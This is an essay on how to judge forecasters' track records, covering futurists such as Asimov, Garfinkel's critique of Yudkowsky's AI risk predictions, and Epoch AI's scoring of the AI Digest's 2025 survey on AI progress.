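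Average error is also a poor measure of a forecaster whose job is to warn of disasters. If a crash would cost an investor 20 times as much as the precaution that prevents the loss, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of a crash is above 5%. A forecaster who warns the investor at that point will usually be wrong but may still be useful. The forecaster would be easier to grade if the warning stated that probability.

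Denrell overstates his case when he says that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. Suppose guessers get bold forecasts right 5% of the time, and one forecaster in 100 is skilled and gets them right half the time. Someone who has made only two bold forecasts, both correct, then has about an even chance of being skilled. Two successes in 50 attempts would instead suggest a guesser, since guessing would produce two or three on average.

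### Grading the futurists

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky wanted to know whether people had ever been able to say anything useful about the distant future. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Among the predictions that Arb could call clearly right or wrong, Asimov and Clarke were right a little under half the time, and Heinlein was right about a third of the time. Karnofsky concluded that the record of futurists seemed "fine".

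Later that year Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, reached a much harsher verdict. He graded other futurists, including Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Michio Kaku, and found that most were rarely right. Kurzweil's score was about 7%. Luu also found that the more accurate forecasters tended to know their subject in depth and learn from their errors.

The percentages describe different people, so they are consistent with each other. But a grader's choices can produce a gap this large even for one author. Three predictions from Asimov's 1964 New York Times essay about life in 2014 show how.

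Asimov's first prediction was that robots would exist but be "neither common nor very good." That sounds right, but he didn't say how many robots would count as common, and a car factory was already using a robot in 1964. One grader might mark the prediction correct, another might reject it as too vague, and a third might mark it correct but give it almost no credit for difficulty. Arb accounted for difficulty by also rating how hard each prediction was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

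Asimov also predicted that appliances would have no electric cords because they would run on long-lived radioisotope batteries. By 2014 people had many cordless devices, but their batteries were chemical, and refrigerators still had cords. A generous grader would give him credit for the cordless devices, while a strict one would mark the prediction wrong.

Finally, he expected 6.5 billion people in the world and 350 million in the United States. The world figure was about a tenth too low and the American figure about a tenth too high, so both are right if the grader allows an error of 15% and wrong if she allows 5%.

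A lenient grader could therefore give Asimov three out of three, while a strict one who agreed on every fact about 2014 could discard the prediction about robots and give him none out of two.

Judging a percentage also requires a baseline. Most specific claims about life fifty years ahead are false, so a random list of them would do far worse than half, and getting almost half right is more impressive than it would be with coin tosses. Karnofsky's "fine" is fair if the predictions were mostly hard ones. That doesn't mean a reader should plan around the next prediction by any of these writers, since more than half of their clear ones were wrong.

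### Early mistakes

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argues that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other smart people who have thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, listed six examples of what he considered overconfidence. He called them "cherry-picked" and said a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the selective list was fair because Yudkowsky already commanded great respect and often drew attention to his own successes.

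A sample chosen that way can refute a claim that Yudkowsky is hardly ever wrong, but it can't show how often he is wrong. Garfinkel also classed only two of the six as clear failures. Most of the others depend on whether the reader accepts a criticism of Yudkowsky's arguments.

Yudkowsky's two clearly failed forecasts are old. In 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". In 2001, he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither had happened by 2020, the latest date in either forecast.

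Garfinkel's heading for the first case, about predicting near-term extinction from nanotechnology, leaves out a condition. In the passage he quotes, Yudkowsky gave a date for the technology and considered its deliberate misuse a virtual certainty, but he also wrote that humanity would either create superintelligence or wipe itself out. He was therefore predicting extinction only if superintelligence didn't come first. The forecast still failed, because the technology that was supposed to start the race between the two never arrived.

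Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. One commenter compared criticising him for the 1999 essay to criticising somebody for their old school essays. Garfinkel replied that people don't usually found an organisation and spend years on a problem because of a school essay. He also thought the old mistake was relevant because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's current view that another new technology will probably kill everyone soon.

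Garfinkel has the stronger argument in this exchange, though the forecasts should count for less because they are old. A forecast stays in a person's record even after he changes his mind and disavows it. It should count for much less if he has identified what went wrong and avoided it in later forecasts. By Garfinkel's account, Yudkowsky's writing about his early errors mainly explains why he was slow to worry about misaligned AI, not why his dates were wrong.

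Any discount for age also has to apply to successes. An admirer who wants to ignore what Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 about when AI would arrive can't give him full credit for anything he got right that year.

### Right direction, wrong mechanism

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined that a small team with some deep insights would go down into a basement and write a program smart enough to reprogram itself, leading to an intelligence explosion. Hanson thought that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data. Garfinkel argues that later developments support Hanson's view, because recent AI progress has needed enormous amounts of both.

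Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky suggested economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week, but a footnote shows that Hanson had raised the figure in the debate. Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right", except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of work before the AI reached a critical point. Garfinkel says, correctly, that his own argument would still hold with a smaller number, but anyone grading the forecast should use Yudkowsky's answer.

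As with a scenario, the grader can split the view into claims. The claim that a small team could do it with little computing power looks wrong so far. The claim that AI would speed up its own development is still open. It looks stronger in late 2026 than when Garfinkel wrote, since METR has estimated that AI is already greatly accelerating Anthropic's progress, although Anthropic is a company with vast data centres, not a small team with little computing power. Hanson's record in the debate isn't perfect either. He praised Cyc, a project that Garfinkel says now looks like a dead end.

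The broader claim, that AI could become extremely powerful and dangerous, was unusual in 2008, so Yudkowsky deserves credit for taking it seriously early. One commenter on Garfinkel's post wrote that effective altruists had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and found this much more compelling than any of Garfinkel's examples. That shift shows his arguments were persuasive, but it is weaker evidence that they were correct, because some of those people may have been deferring to him.

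A wrong mechanism matters most when somebody wants to rely on the forecaster's next prediction. Suppose a consultant said in 1990 that machines would read X-rays by 2025 because engineers would write down all the rules that radiologists use. If machines do it by learning from millions of old films instead, she gets credit for the outcome. But if she uses her theory to predict which job machines will take over next, she will look for jobs with clear rules when she should look for jobs with plenty of examples, so her earlier success gives little reason to trust the new forecast.

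The same commenter objected that most people without a mixed record have never made a big claim, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". This is a fair warning about selection, because a cautious expert who publishes nothing can't be shown to be wrong. Garfinkel answered that being an unusually original thinker is different from giving probabilities that deserve unusual weight.

How much the difference matters depends on what the reader has to decide. The commenter argued that halving Yudkowsky's probabilities would seldom change which research a funder supports. Another commenter gave a counterexample: work to prevent pandemics that could end humanity is useful only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. A 99.99% chance that AI will kill everyone reduces the value of that work by a factor of 10,000, while a chance below 50% reduces it by a factor of less than two. The second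 commenter had heard the 99.99% figure only second-hand and allowed that someone might have misremembered it. Yudkowsky can therefore deserve a lot of credit for raising a question and much less for his numerical answer to it.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

Much of the argument about Yudkowsky's record would never have started if he had answered written questions at the time, as 421 people did when they took the AI Digest's survey of AI progress in 2025. The organisers specified the deadline and what they would measure, and recorded each person's numerical forecasts. When Epoch AI compared the answers with the results, nobody had to ask what "likely" meant or search for the original wording, though some disputes remained.

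| Question | Median forecast | Result | What remained in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | OpenAI measured the score at the start and Epoch AI the score at the end |
| RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 | The result covers one model and five of the seven tasks |
| OSWorld, a test of computer use | 60% | 72.6% | The test's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July |
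| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | The starting figure was out of date |
| Whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion to "high" | 40% | None | OpenAI dropped the category |

Most of these disputes are about how the outcome is measured, and a careful question writer can prevent some of them. For example, the organisers could have saved a fixed copy of the OSWorld tasks or named the company whose measurement would count.

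Evaluators can sometimes work out how much a dispute matters. The survey gave the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. The total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Epoch AI calculated that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so the old figure only partly explains why their forecasts were too low.

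Respondents could also give an 80% interval for each answer. Across seven questions, about 77% of the intervals contained the true value (calculated from Epoch AI's figures), close to the ideal 80%. For revenue, only 58% did. That is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, because all 111 people who gave an interval were predicting the same number, so one surprising result could fall outside most of their intervals.

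A recorded answer can still produce two different scores. The report on the 2022 forecasting tournament suggested that its superforecasters gave an AI at least a 5% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later review, puts their figure at 2.3% and that of experts in the field at 8.6%. The forecasters had given dates, and the two superforecaster figures presumably come from different ways of turning a group's dates into one probability. Yudkowsky's 16% beats the superforecasters by about 2.8 bits if their figure is 2.3%, but by at most 1.7 bits if it is at least 5%.

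The verdict also depends on which questions are considered. Across four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. But the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which they expected to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and which actually cost $7.50. Someone who saw only the AI questions might wrongly conclude that superforecasters always underestimate technology.

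The AI Digest's organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise three other risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI credits the respondents with getting the first two right, since both medians were above 50%. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time. If OpenAI had kept the persuasion category and left its rating unchanged, the average over four questions would have been 0.23, slightly better than answering 50%. If it had kept the category and raised the rating, the average would have been 0.28.
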